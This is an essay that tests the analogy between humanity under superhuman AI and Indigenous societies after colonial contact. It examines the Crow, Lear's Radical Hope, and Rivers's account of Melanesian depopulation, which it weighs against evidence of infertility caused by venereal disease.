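# Would Life Alongside Superhuman AI Resemble the Collapse of Societies After Colonial Contact?

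## What is being compared and where the comparison came from

Anthropologists use the term "culture contact" for sustained dealings between societies that previously had little to do with each other. Between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, European empires and the states their settlers founded made contact with hundreds of smaller societies in the Americas, Australia and the Pacific, and were nearly always far more powerful. Epidemics killed large parts of many populations. Settlers and governments took land, moved people onto reservations and suppressed their ceremonies and laws. High rates of suicide, drinking and early death followed in many communities, and persist in some. Missionaries, officials and scholars who saw this often wrote that the people had lost heart, as if meeting a stronger society had by itself taken away their reasons for going on.

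Some writers on artificial intelligence treat that history as a forecast. They expect superhuman AI, meaning AI that does nearly all work better than the best people, to affect humanity as the newcomers affected the peoples they met. Nobody has yet lived alongside such AI, so it is natural to look for the closest case in history. A forecast of this kind depends on getting the history right, and the causes of what happened after contact have long been disputed.

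The argument is a causal chain:

1. A society meets something that outdoes it at everything it values.
2. Its ablest members, who owed their standing to skill, lose confidence.
3. Because other people took their standards from those members, the society's shared purposes fail.
4. Despair, dependency and falling births follow.

Any of these steps can fail to follow from the one before. A hunter who meets people with better weapons may buy one and remain the best hunter in the district. The most skilled people may lose rank without their neighbours losing their sense of purpose. And the despair may be real but have a different cause that also came with colonial contact, such as smallpox or a land law.

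### From NASA to HackerNoon

The comparison began with extraterrestrials. In November 1959 NASA hired the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, to plan studies of how space exploration might affect society. In the resulting report, *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities*, Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) considered what would follow if radio astronomers detected an intelligent species. They called the consequences unpredictable and pointed to history, in which some societies sure of their place in the universe had "disintegrated when confronted by a superior society" and others had "survived even though changed".

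People who cite the report tend to remember the first half of that sentence, but the second half matters as much. According to the passage from the main volume that Gizmodo's *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice About Extraterrestrial Life* reproduces, the societies that survived usually did so by "paying the price" of changed values, attitudes and behaviour. The main volume also refers to "previously unfamiliar societies espousing different ideas and different life ways", where the summary has a "superior" society. In the summary's version, the damage comes from being inferior, but in the main volume's it could come from the strain of living with people who think differently. Writers on AI have only the first cause in mind.

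The team also did not present any of this as a finding. According to the Brookings Institution's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*, the discussion of alien life took up about two of the report's 186 pages. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Cora Du Bois reviewed parts of the draft, but the passage does not name any society that disintegrated or survived. In a separate volume of notes, *Footnotes for Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities*, Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) recommended a comparative study of how what they called "primitive societies" had responded to technologically advanced ones. The study was meant to find out why "some thrived, some endured, and some died."

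The same notes contain an early version of the idea that the most capable people suffer most. Michael and colleagues reported speculation that scientists and engineers might be "the most devastated" by the discovery of superior beings, because their professions rest on the mastery of nature and a more advanced understanding might overturn all their theories. They thought the study of human motives and history was safer, since that subject would presumably remain humanity's own. It would be less clearly safe with a superhuman AI trained on human writing.

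Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, applied the comparison to AI in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*. A conference talk about a program that was learning the board game Go by playing against itself had led him to ask whether human history "might go the way of the Incas", who had faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". Civilizations have always explained the world to themselves in some way, through religion, reason, history or ideology. Kissinger feared that AI would reach decisions that human language could not explain, and that people would then live in a world they could no longer interpret in terms that meant anything to them.

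This worry about AI is serious, but the conquest of Peru is weak evidence for it. An epidemic and a civil war had badly damaged the Inca state before Spanish soldiers and their Andean allies conquered it, so bewilderment was at most one cause of its fall. Kissinger mentioned the Incas in a single sentence, phrased as a question, and did not try to show that failing to understand the Spanish caused their defeat.

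By 2026 the comparison was in wider use, often to make a point about power. The American economics blogger Noah Smith opened *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) with a line credited to Charlo, a nineteenth-century Salish chief, about a newcomer with whom "night enters our future". Smith likened the coming years to sleeping next to a tiger and concluded that humanity's destiny is now mostly out of its own hands. In September, Huxiu's Chinese essay *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026, roughly "greeting a future of deep disempowerment") drew on Smith and explicitly compared people under AI with Native Americans who permanently lost control of their fate after the European conquest. An editorial in the magazine *The Point* drew a separate parallel with the Crow of the northern Plains.

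The fullest statement of the causal chain is HackerNoon's *The True Danger of AI*, the lead essay in the technology site's 29 April 2026 newsletter. Its author dismisses the fear that machines will kill everyone and instead predicts a civilization-wide loss of self-worth. The evidence is Indigenous history, told as a series of humiliations. A teenager with a scoped rifle outclasses the tribe's best hunter, factory-made packaging and plastic toys make the finest carver's work look crude, and antibiotics and surgery outdo the shaman. The society's most skilled people lose confidence, and then suicide, alcoholism and crime rise and births fall. According to the author, historians and anthropologists have repeatedly documented that the loss of purpose came before the fall in population and made it worse.

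The essay names none of those historians or anthropologists. It treats the Inuit, the First Nations of Canada and the Native peoples of two continents as having gone through one experience with one result, whereas the Brookings team had seen at least three. The author accepts that new diseases killed up to 90 per cent of some populations, and grants that modern medicine should spare humanity anything similar. But deaths on that scale would account for most of the population decline without any failure of will, which weakens the essay's argument. The essay also never mentions land seizure, forced removal or compulsory schooling, so the only causes it considers besides being outclassed are disease and violence.

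The author also sees an early stage of the same spiral in today's birth rates, citing South Korea, Italy, Spain and Japan. Fertility in those countries fell below replacement long before AI could do anyone's job, and no stronger society had conquered them in the meantime. Low fertility evidently has other causes, so it is weak evidence that a people is demoralized.

Still, the essay states the psychological claim in a way that evidence could support or undermine. The author also anticipates the objection that governments could tax the machines and pay everyone an income, and replies that a monthly cheque will not restore dignity, because people want to matter as well as to consume.

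### Meaning, agency and the word "collapse"

These writers worry about different losses. For Kissinger and HackerNoon, the loss is mostly of meaning, a person's sense that what they do matters and makes sense by standards they share with others. For Smith and Huxiu, it is mainly of agency, the ability of a person or group to make choices that change what happens. A person can have one without much of the other. A monk under a strict rule may have a great deal of meaning but few choices, while an heir with a fortune may have many choices but little meaning. If Indigenous communities suffered mainly from losing control over their own affairs, their history is much weaker evidence about people who keep that control and only stop being the best at things.

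A loss of meaning may be hard to repair because shared standards take time to form. A common reply is that people who lose their work can turn to family, sport, hobbies or civic life. The philosopher John Danaher goes further, arguing that work is on balance bad for people, so automation would free them for better things. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026) answers that the existence of other good activities does not make them available to a particular person, whose identity and social world formed around the old one. A surgeon with thirty years of practice can enjoy gardening without it ever replacing surgery in her life. The argument is persuasive about individuals during a transition, which is Scripter's focus. It does not show that a whole society would despair, or that children who grew up after the change would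 miss what their parents had lost.

Demoralization means a widespread loss of purpose, confidence and hope in a community, not one person's depression or a general mood of complaint. Dependency means relying on another party for necessities one cannot get elsewhere, on terms one does not set. A community that lives on rations from a single government agency is dependent in this sense, but a city that relies on farmers for food is not, because it can buy from others and bargain over the price.

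"Collapse" is harder to define, and many people reject it. The word fits some events well enough, such as steep falls in population and the end of states and particular institutions, but it is usually false as a description of peoples. In *Indigenous Peoples and AI*, Kasosi, a Maasai writer for the rights organization Cultural Survival, puts the number of Indigenous people alive today at over 476 million. They have governments, courts, schools and scholars, and they too will live with whatever AI becomes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities*, Sangma, who is Garo, asks where Indigenous peoples will be in the age of AI after being "left out of rooms and histories and memories". Treating them only as a warning to everyone else leaves them out again. In *Who says ‘we’ white man?*, Wertheim (2026) asks a related question about who "we" covers when people discuss the risks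 of AI.

Treating collapse as final is disrespectful, and it also leaves out evidence. An account that stops at the worst decade misses the recoveries, which may hold the best clues to what caused the harm. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins mocked the expectation of ruin as "despondency theory" and wrote of an "indigenization of modernity", in which peoples use foreign goods and institutions for their own purposes. It is safer to ask about a particular harm, such as a rise in suicide, a fall in births or the end of a ceremony, than about collapse in general.

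### The scenario and the test

The comparison assumes a future in which AI is superhuman and people still have food, housing, medical care and an income. It excludes extinction, because nobody would be left to become demoralized, and mass poverty, because that would cause misery for familiar reasons. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI takes over human roles, start from a similar premise. In *The Slow Way*, Woodhouse quotes one of them, Raymond Douglas, as saying that with capable enough AI "there won't be anything that only humans can do".

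Even in this scenario, the argument's opening premise is open to doubt. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. The label describes performance at tasks. If people also value things that are not performances, such as bringing up their own children or keeping a promise to a friend, then a machine could surpass them at every task without surpassing them at everything they value. Scripter notes that Danaher and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both considered whether AI might eventually take away sources of meaning outside work too. Bostrom has also explored whether new desires, ambitious projects or competition for status might keep people working indefinitely.

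As of December 2026, only parts of this world have arrived. In February, Smith described AI agents taking over much of software engineering, with human engineers left to check the code. In September, Huxiu used measurements from the research group METR to report that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every six months. In November, according to Wertheim, an Anthropic researcher working with the company's Claude model announced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. People still do most of the world's physical work, hold the offices and own the companies. But some groups, including Go players and mathematicians, already know what it is like to be surpassed by AI.

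To carry over from colonial history to this scenario, a cause has to meet four conditions:

1. It was present in the historical case.
2. It produced the harm, rather than accompanying it.
3. It is likely to occur under superhuman AI.
4. No difference between the two situations cancels its effect.

Epidemic disease easily meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because superhuman AI would not necessarily bring a new plague. Being outclassed is almost certain under superhuman AI, by definition, and it was plainly present wherever steel and rifles arrived. The second condition is harder to establish, because rifles, traders, missionaries, police and measles often reached a community within the same few decades, and we can't tell from a later rise in suicide which of them was responsible.

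Three kinds of evidence help to separate the suspected causes. The simplest is timing. If despair set in a generation after the new tools arrived but soon after the government moved people off their land, the tools are an unlikely cause. A better kind is comparison between neighbouring communities that met the same technology but kept different amounts of control over their own affairs. The best is a reversal, in which one suspected cause went away while the others stayed, and the harm either eased or did not. Few historical cases offer all three, and in the oldest cases the only witnesses who left written records were often the colonizers.

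The fourth condition calls for the most judgement, because differences between the two cases can make the effects of AI either milder or worse than those of colonization. Colonized people could see other people enjoying the rank they had lost. Under AI, all humans would fall behind together, which might make the loss less painful, unless the people who own the machines take the colonizers' place. But a Native hunter could learn to shoot a rifle as well as any settler, whereas no amount of practice would let a person catch up with a machine that keeps improving.

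## The Crow on the reservation

The Crow, who call themselves the Apsáalooke, hunted buffalo on the northern Plains, in what is now southern Montana and northern Wyoming. Several philosophers treat them as a people whose whole way of giving life meaning ended, mainly because of a remark by Plenty Coups (1848–1932), the last traditional Crow chief. In old age, he said of the years after the buffalo disappeared: "After this nothing happened."

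### Smallpox, war and the end of the buffalo

Contact had already done enormous damage by the time he was born. Smallpox cut the Crow from an estimated 10,000 people in 1830 to about 2,000 by the middle of the century, according to the Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Blackfeet Reservation Timeline* (2017), which also covers the Crow. Most of the fall in population came before the loss of purpose, while the Crow were still hunting and fighting wars. HackerNoon's essay put the two in the opposite order.

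The survivors had stronger enemies on every side. In about 1843 Lakota Sioux and Cheyenne warriors destroyed a Crow camp on the Tongue River, and Crow men later scouted for the US Army partly in revenge, according to *Cultures Commune in Crow Country*, a history from the reservation news site Four Points Press. In 1876 Plenty Coups fought beside American troops against the Sioux and Cheyenne at the Battle of the Rosebud. He later explained that the Crow made the alliance because they saw no other way to keep their country, not because they loved the whites or hated the Sioux.

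In 1851 the United States recognized 38 million acres as Crow territory. A treaty of 1868 left the Crow 8 million, and by 1904 further cessions had reduced the reservation to about 2.3 million. *Chief Plenty Coups* (Krieg, 1966) recounts that the buffalo had all but disappeared by the time the railroad arrived in 1882. By 1884 the Crow were living on the reservation and eating government rations, and they could not move camp without leaving their food supply behind. Officials threatened to withhold rations from parents who kept their children out of boarding school. Plenty Coups saved a paper from 1887 in which the commander of Fort Custer vouched for him and gave him permission to leave the reservation. The government had also outlawed war between tribes.

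### Counting coups

A coup was a feat of bravery that other people recognized and remembered. To become a chief, a man needed four kinds of coup: touching an enemy in combat, snatching an enemy's weapon, taking a tethered horse from an enemy camp, and leading a war party. None required killing anyone. Krieg credits Plenty Coups with four touches, five captured weapons, four horses and eleven war parties, which made him a chief at about 25. His Crow name means "many achievements".

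These honours also mattered to Crow who were not warriors. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, wrote that war concerned everyone "from cradle to grave". Both girls and boys took their names from a famous man's exploit, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. War was therefore a central institution, meaning a practice on which much of a society's work, ritual and honour depends.

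This contest survived the arrival of new and more powerful foreign goods, which gave the Crow more ways to win honour. They acquired horses only in the early 1700s and got guns by trading with whites. By Plenty Coups's youth, taking a horse and taking a gun both counted as coups.

Confinement and the ban on war had the opposite effect. In 1860, a Crow man who crept up to a Sioux camp and came back without a horse had failed at something everyone understood. On the reservation, taking a Sioux horse was theft and a matter for the police, and a man who stayed at home had not failed at anything.

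In November 1887 Wraps-his-Tail, whom whites called Sword Bearer, led about 200 Crow in an armed demonstration against reservation conditions. It ended in a clash with troops from Fort Custer in which only Wraps-his-Tail died. At a centenary conference covered by the American Historical Association (1988), the historian Allen Clark attributed the revolt partly to resentment among young warriors who could no longer win war honours.

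### Lear's reading of "nothing happened"

The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) on Plenty Coups's remark. The remark seems false if taken literally, because Plenty Coups married, farmed and travelled to Washington after the buffalo had gone. A sympathetic listener will assume that he was describing grief or depression, especially as he had just said that "the hearts of my people fell to the ground".

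Lear thought this reading was too quick. As Nader Chokr explains in a 2007 review also titled *Radical Hope*, the reading turns a claim about the world into a claim about a state of mind. It does this because the listener has already decided what could be true. Lear asked what would have to be true for the remark to be correct.

Lear's answer starts from the idea that what an event counts as depends on concepts, and that concepts depend on shared practices. A movement of the arm is a vote, a greeting or a coup because of the practices around it. Lear imagined a woman who orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead. She cannot have her meal, but she has still placed an order. If the institution of restaurants disappeared, nothing she said could be an order. Similarly, a Crow warrior could once plant his coup-stick in the ground before an enemy, vow to defend the spot,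 and be beaten. After war between tribes ended, he could neither succeed nor fail at this.

The loss then spreads to other concepts. Courage had meant particular acts on a battlefield, so people no longer knew what a brave person should do. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 2007, asked what it means to be a father "if you can't hand on the skills of a warrior". *When the buffalo went away*, by vishalblog, reprints a passage in which Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, says, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." She said the Crow had never struck their children, but she had taken a strap to a granddaughter who ran off to a dance with a young man, and had felt ashamed.

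This loss differs from depression. A depressed warrior in 1860 could recover and join the next raid, but by 1890 there were no raids to join, so even a cheerful warrior had nothing to do that counted. Lear concluded that every culture is vulnerable to such a loss, and that people are poorly equipped to foresee it because they can think only with the concepts they already have.

If Lear is right, the harm had a different cause from the one proposed in the HackerNoon article. A government stopped the Crow from counting coups while their best warriors were still at their peak, and nobody had outclassed them at it. According to Chokr, the whites never defeated the Crow in battle.

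### The chickadee

Lear was just as interested in what Plenty Coups did next. At nine or ten, Plenty Coups had gone alone into the Crazy Mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys customarily did. He dreamed that the buffalo vanished into a hole in the ground and that spotted buffalo, which were cattle, came out in their place. Then a storm flattened a forest except for one tree, which held the Chickadee's lodge. The Chickadee was the weakest of his kind in body but the strongest in mind, because he listened to others and learned from their successes and failures.

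The boy told the dream to the elders, and one of them, Yellow Bear, interpreted it in public. He said that whites would take over the country and the buffalo would disappear for good, but the Crow might keep their land if they learned to listen as the chickadee does. The theologians Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole, who retell the dream in their Christian Century piece *Radical Hope*, stress that the dream became part of the tribe's common life.

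Lear calls the attitude he found in this dream radical hope. It is hope for a good that the person does not yet have the concepts to understand, unlike ordinary hope for something a person can describe, such as a good harvest. Plenty Coups could not say what a good Crow life without war would consist of, but he could trust that there would be one and that paying attention to other people would help the Crow find it. He also had to replace the battlefield idea of courage with a broader one, which meant facing an uncertain situation clearly, without hiding from it or lashing out.

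His conduct on the reservation fits this description. He took up farming and opened a store. When a US Senate committee came in 1883 to press for land, he asked for cattle and houses and said the Crow still needed rations because they knew nothing about farming yet. Two years later he disowned a lease of nearly the whole reservation to Colorado cattlemen, saying he had been deceived into signing it. The lease never took effect. At a council in 1890 he demanded that ranchers on Crow land give half their jobs to Crow workers and pay them the same as white men. He told young people that whites could use their knowledge to oppress the Crow, and that the Crow should acquire that knowledge too.

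The policy's largest success came late, against a bill that a Montana senator introduced in 1910 to open the rest of the reservation to homesteaders. Plenty Coups recruited Robert Yellowtail, a younger Crow with legal knowledge, and after seven years they and other tribal members defeated the bill, according to the National Park Service's *Chief Plenty Coups*. The Crow used education and alliance to keep their remaining land, which they could not have held by force, but they had already lost nearly 36 million acres.

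### Did the concepts die?

Lear relied heavily on four English words from a closing note in the 1930 biography by Frank Linderman, a Montana writer and former trapper. In the note, Linderman explained that Plenty Coups refused to talk about his later life. The chief spoke through a translator, as Toole points out in *Negotiating Evidence*. The Montana Historical Society's *Sign-Talker with a Straight Tongue* credits Linderman with recording Plains Indian tales and customs faithfully, but his general reputation for care doesn't establish the exact wording of one phrase. Still, Linderman probably didn't invent the sentiment. Two Leggings, another Crow warrior of that generation, said of the reservation years, "nothing happened after that. We just lived."

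The rest of the note allows for a simpler explanation. Plenty Coups told Linderman that Linderman already knew that part of the story, and added, "You saw what happened to us when the buffalo went away." He would hardly have said "what happened to us" if he believed that nothing could happen any longer. He may not have wanted to go over a painful time with a white friend who had lived through it too. Or he may have been telling his life the way a warrior would, as a record of deeds that ended when the wars did.

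In the Notre Dame Institute for Social Concerns' interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear said that he did not know what Plenty Coups had meant and was asking what Plenty Coups might have meant if his statement was true. Lear's book therefore shows how losing concepts could harm a people, but not that it did harm the Crow.

Plenty Coups also seems to have confidently used some of the supposedly lost concepts. "I am their Chief, I will talk for them," he told the council in 1890. Krieg reproduces a speech, taken from a writer he does not name, in which Plenty Coups scolds his people for losing their courage to self-pity and tells them to stop mourning, pray and go to work. If the speech is authentic, he saw real demoralization around him and described it in the psychological terms that Lear set aside. Late in life he said of the alliance with the whites, "my heart sings because we acted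 as we did".

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009) argued that Lear shifted between two claims, that a way of life had become impossible and that it had become unintelligible. Dreyfus compared the first to losing the person one loves and the second to falling out of love. Someone who loses a loved one still understands the old life and longs to have it back, while someone who has fallen out of love can no longer see what the attraction was. Both of Lear's restaurant stories describe the first kind of loss, since a person could miss restaurants very much.

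The historical evidence is fairly clear that the Crow still understood what a coup was and why a man would want one, even after they had lost the occasions for counting coups. Plenty Coups offered to tell Linderman much more about war and horse-stealing, and the young men of 1887 wanted war honours badly enough to risk their lives.

The concept even came back into use. Joe Medicine Crow, born on the reservation in 1913, served as an American scout in Germany in the Second World War. He led war parties behind enemy lines, touched and disarmed a German soldier, and drove off some fifty horses while singing a Crow victory song. According to Windspeaker, he did not realize that he had completed the four deeds required of a war chief, but the Crow did, and he became their last war chief. In Smithsonian magazine's *Remembering Dr. Joe Medicine Crow*, a Crow writer recalls Crow children acting out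 his exploits on ponies beside the Little Bighorn, and says he taught them that their people were "victors, not victims".

Lear had written that after the end of intertribal warfare "nothing can count as counting coups". But the Crow decide what counts as a coup, and they counted acts such as disarming a German. That answers a defender of Lear who objects that such acts did nothing to protect Crow hunting grounds, which Lear took to be the original point of the practice. Lear himself later recognized another case. After the Crow curator Nina Sanders had fought for a year over the design of an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear took this as the old concept returning in a form that Plenty Coups could not have imagined, which is what radical hope was supposed to be open to. The concept's return also means that its loss was temporary.

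Chokr asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow in any recognizable way. The tribe now has around 14,000 enrolled members, according to Partnership With Native Americans' *Montana*. It rejected the federal government's model of tribal organization in 1934 and adopted its own constitution in 1948. It runs a college, and the Crow language, ceremonies and the annual Crow Fair continue. Chokr's test would also have excluded the buffalo-hunting Crow of 1850, because they depended on horses, which their ancestors had never seen. But when Lear spoke at the tribal college, elders asked him how the Jews had avoided extinction, because they did not know whether their own people would still be there in fifty years.

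Hauerwas and Toole object to Lear using the story at all. They call his insights "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide" because he offers the Crow as a source of hope to the society that destroyed their way of life. They also distrust his preference for Plenty Coups over the Sioux leader Sitting Bull, who refused to cooperate and supported the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that promised the return of the buffalo. Taylor sides with Plenty Coups, whom he considers more in touch with reality. The outcomes cannot show which leader was right, because the army wanted the Crow as allies and the Sioux did not have the same choice.

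The Crow case is weak evidence about causes because so many changes came close together. The Crow lost most of their land in 1868, but they lost the buffalo, the freedom to travel and the right to fight within a few years of one another, while rations and compulsory schooling arrived and the government took still more land. Taylor links the closing down of cultures to drinking, domestic violence and despair in many Indigenous communities, but he gives no figures that would separate the effects of losing concepts from those of losing land. He also thinks badly run reservations made matters worse.

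### Merit as the modern coup

*On Preservation*, an editorial in the magazine The Point, applies the argument to AI. It argues that critics of large language models worry too much about jobs, energy and inequality and too little about the concepts people need to argue about such things. Its main example is merit. People in modern societies disagree about who deserves praise and money, but they use the idea of merit to argue about it, much as the Crow used coups to settle who deserved honour.

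Merit depends on distinguishing what a person did from what someone or something else did for them. Companies now sell machines that will complete almost any task and let the user take the credit. The editors expect children who grow up with such offers to gradually lose this distinction, until doing the work oneself seems a harmless hobby, like using a typewriter. They see the same danger for authenticity, expertise and deliberation. They ask what is left of the idea of romantic love if it makes no difference whether a lover or a language model composed a love letter.

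Lear's own test counts against part of this. Counting coup ended when a warrior could no longer even fail at it. A student can still try to write an essay and fail, even with AI available. Complaints about cheating also show that people understand merit well enough to resent others faking it. The damage so far is that AI has made it harder to tell who did the work, and supervised exams or live performances can fix that. But the editors' prediction is about a later generation, so present-day complaints cannot refute it.

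The editors anticipate another objection, that modern societies are too varied to lose everything at once. Taylor made this point long before language models existed. He imagined a computer designer, a champion footballer and a violinist whose whole fields disappear overnight. Each would suffer badly but could still succeed as a spouse, an earner or a church member, by standards that don't depend on the lost field. A Crow warrior had no such alternatives. The editors concede that nothing today is as unified as Crow life was, but reply that people who disagree about almost everything still share a few concepts, and that those concepts can fail.

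Taylor's reassurance is weaker for superhuman AI, which would affect every field of skill at once. He considered the loss of one field at a time, with others left for people to move into. People could still be spouses, friends and believers, roles in which honour does not usually depend on being the best. How much they would lose therefore depends largely on how much of modern self-respect rests on skill, and we can't determine that from the Crow's experience.

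The editors also argue that AI could be worse than the reservation. The Crow lost a particular way of life but kept the intellect, imagination and practical reasoning they needed to make another. The editors say some technology founders regard those faculties as outdated and think progress must leave them behind. People who had given them up could not do what Plenty Coups did, because the chickadee survives by thinking. But this argument is about what certain founders want, and a machine can surpass human reasoning without anyone ceasing to reason. The writer of vishalblog has a simpler worry about speed. The buffalo disappeared once, and the Crow had decades to find new standards. If AI keeps improving, each new source of honour might fail before people have settled into it.

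For this reason the editors do not recommend radical hope. They want people to protect the concepts they have now by limiting AI in schools and public decisions and by keeping places where people read, write and argue without it. The Crow's history gives this advice some support. Medicine Crow grew up long after the last raids, but his elders still trained him in a warrior's endurance, with long walks and plunges into icy water. Because they had kept up the training and the stories when there was no war to use them in, other Crow could recognize what he had done in Germany.

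## Loss of interest in life and population decline in Melanesia

The English physician and anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers argued in *The Psychological Factor* (1922) that Melanesians were dying out mainly because colonial rule had taken away their interest in life. Melanesia is the group of south-west Pacific islands that includes the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. His essay is the classic argument that demoralization can cause a population to decline. Rivers thought he had birth and marriage figures that could isolate this effect, whereas nobody collected comparable figures for the Crow that would separate the effect of losing war honours from that of losing land.

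The population decline was real. From one hilltop on San Cristoval, in the Solomons, a missionary could see the sites of 46 villages, only three of them still inhabited. Vulua, a community in what is now Vanuatu, had shrunk in twenty years from at least 200 people to a handful, hardly any of them children.

Rivers accepted that diseases from Europe, such as measles and dysentery, caused many of the deaths. He also blamed alcohol, firearms, badly ventilated houses and European clothes, which islanders bathed in and wore until the cloth fell apart. But he considered all of these only the immediate causes, and thought they did so much damage because the people had already lost interest in living.

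### Counting marriages on Simbo

Rivers developed his genealogical method in the Torres Strait in 1898. He started with one person, asked for the names of that person's real parents, and then asked for every marriage and child in order of birth. He repeated the questions for each child. To avoid confusion, he used only five English terms (father, mother, child, husband and wife), since an islander might also call an uncle "father". Using this method for a whole island produced a family register that reached back before any census.

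In 1908 Rivers and his colleague Arthur Hocart spent almost four months on Simbo, a small island in the western Solomons that Europeans called Eddystone. According to Hviding and Berg's *The Ethnographic Experiment in Island Melanesia*, Hocart wrote down most of the surviving genealogies. The genealogies covered nearly the whole population, and Rivers sorted the marriages in them roughly into three generations.

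| Generation | Marriages | Children | Children per marriage | Childless marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 207 | 447 | 2.2 | 19.4% |
| Middle | 295 | 379 | 1.3 | 46.1% |
| Youngest | probably 110 | 72 | 0.7 | 52.7% |

Project Canterbury's online transcription of the essay has "no" where the last number of marriages should be. This is almost certainly a misreading of "110", which fits Rivers's percentages.

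The youngest generation's figures are the least reliable, because many of those couples could still have children. Rivers set aside 9.1 per cent of their marriages as doubtful and expected the number of children to rise somewhat. The change between the two older generations is more reliable. People may have forgotten some childless couples of their grandparents' time, which would make that generation look more fertile than it was. Rivers thought this unlikely on Simbo, where he had checked the genealogies against several informants. He was less sure about Vella Lavella, a larger island nearby, where he had only a sample. Childlessness there had risen from 12.1 per cent in the oldest generation, and no couple in the youngest had more than two children.

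Rivers then looked for the usual causes of depopulation on Simbo and found almost none. The people remembered no severe epidemic, drank little alcohol and still wore their own dress. Few had left to work on plantations, and no white missionary had ever lived there. He was struck by how little zest they had for life, which he put down largely to the British ban on head-hunting.

### What the ban on head-hunting removed

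Head-hunters from Simbo raided other islands and brought back heads, or captives to kill later. The islanders offered the heads to their ancestors' ghosts when they built a chief's house, made a new canoe or buried a chief. A raid lasted a few weeks and the fighting often only a few hours, but the preparations could take years. Custom required new canoes for each expedition, and the builders worked on them for many months, with rites and feasts along the way. The feasts gave people a reason to grow more food and breed more pigs, and the largest were held after a successful raid.

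Head-hunting was therefore a central institution, as counting coups was for the Crow. When officials suppressed it as a kind of warfare, they also removed the main reason for building canoes and much of the reason for gardening, and undermined the religion. Colonial police destroyed the war canoes, and the Royal Navy sent gunboats against communities that resisted.

According to Hviding and Berg, foreign technology had earlier intensified raiding, because by the later nineteenth century steel tools made war canoes quicker to build and islanders could regularly get firearms. The people of Simbo had met a society with far better tools and used those tools to do more of what they already valued, until a government made them stop. Ending the raids also benefited other islanders. Rivers himself noted that raiders from Simbo and Roviana had almost certainly depopulated the northern end of the island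 of Ysabel.

Rivers proposed two ways in which a loss of interest in life could shrink a population. The first was that sick people gave up and died. Long-term European residents often told him of islanders who had seemed healthy, fell slightly ill, said they would die, and died within days. He also believed that Melanesians could die within hours or days of learning that an enemy had put a spell on them. He reasoned that if a belief could kill people who wanted to live, an infection would easily kill people who had lost that desire.

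Second, couples decided against having children. People throughout Melanesia knew methods of abortion, and Rivers thought abortion and attempts at contraception were the main reason for the fall in births. He reported that islanders asked why they should have children "only to work for the white man".

This remark is poor evidence for a loss of interest in life. Parents who say it have a clear idea of a life worth living and expect their children to be denied it. They are complaining about subjection, which is a loss of agency more than of meaning. Rivers also gave no count of abortions, and said only that people believed the contraceptive measures worked.

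He pointed to two kinds of community that were doing well. In districts strong enough to keep Europeans out, people were still vigorous and numerous. In communities that had enthusiastically adopted Christianity, the population was growing after an initial drop. A couple who married on the Christian island of Nguna in about 1850 had 23 living descendants. By contrast, a Vulua man named Rathati, who married a decade earlier, had fifteen grandchildren but only three great-grandchildren who grew up, none of whom had children.

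Comparing communities was a sound idea, but these communities also differed in their exposure to disease. A district that kept Europeans out also avoided some of the infections that sailors and traders carried. Among the converts, strict Christian rules about sex may have slowed the spread of venereal disease. Rivers also gave no figures for either kind of community, apart from a few family trees.

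He proposed replacing the banned practices with others that served the same purpose. A pig's head could replace a human one, and canoe races, fishing and trade could give people new reasons to build boats. He wanted Melanesians to have a real share in running local industries, because drying coconuts for export took little time and interested nobody. He doubted that any of this would be enough without religion, which he expected Christianity to supply. He also insisted that changes should grow out of the people's own institutions and have their consent. The proposal is reasonable, but he had no trial of it to report.

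### The infection Rivers discounted

Rivers knew that syphilis and gonorrhoea were both present on Simbo, but he judged that they had done little harm. Gonorrhoea is easy to underestimate because most infected women have no symptoms, as Szreter explains in his *Introduction* to *The Hidden Affliction*, a 2019 volume on the history of infertility. The bacteria destroy the tiny hairs that carry an egg along the fallopian tube, and can leave the tube blocked. In men, they can block the duct in which sperm mature. A couple can therefore become infertile without either partner feeling ill.

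Bayliss-Smith (2020), in *Population Decline in Island Melanesia*, argues that sexually transmitted infections, especially gonorrhoea, caused the severe fall in fertility on Simbo and Vella Lavella. Simbo had many opportunities for infection because whalers and traders had favoured the island as a port of call since the late eighteenth century. Bayliss-Smith considers Rivers's evidence for a psychological cause weak.

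Rivers's own figures fit infection better than low spirits. Among Simbo couples who had children, the average number fell only from about 2.7 in the oldest generation to about 2.4 in the middle one. Roughly three-quarters of the fall in children per marriage came from a rise in the share of couples who had none. If dispirited couples had been limiting their families, many would probably have stopped after one or two children. It is hard to believe that nearly half of all couples prevented every birth throughout their marriages with the methods available to them. An infection that sterilized many women when they were young would produce that pattern.

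The best direct evidence comes from Tabar, an island off New Ireland in Papua New Guinea whose population was also shrinking. The physician Roy Scragg studied the islanders in the early 1950s, taking medical histories, examining semen under a microscope and X-raying women's fallopian tubes. He recounts this research in *Community Infertility in Papua New Guinea*. Szreter reports that Scragg found very high rates of sterility in men and of blockage in both tubes in women. The islanders still wanted children. Childless, infected older men were so desperate for heirs that they sought young partners, which spread the infection.

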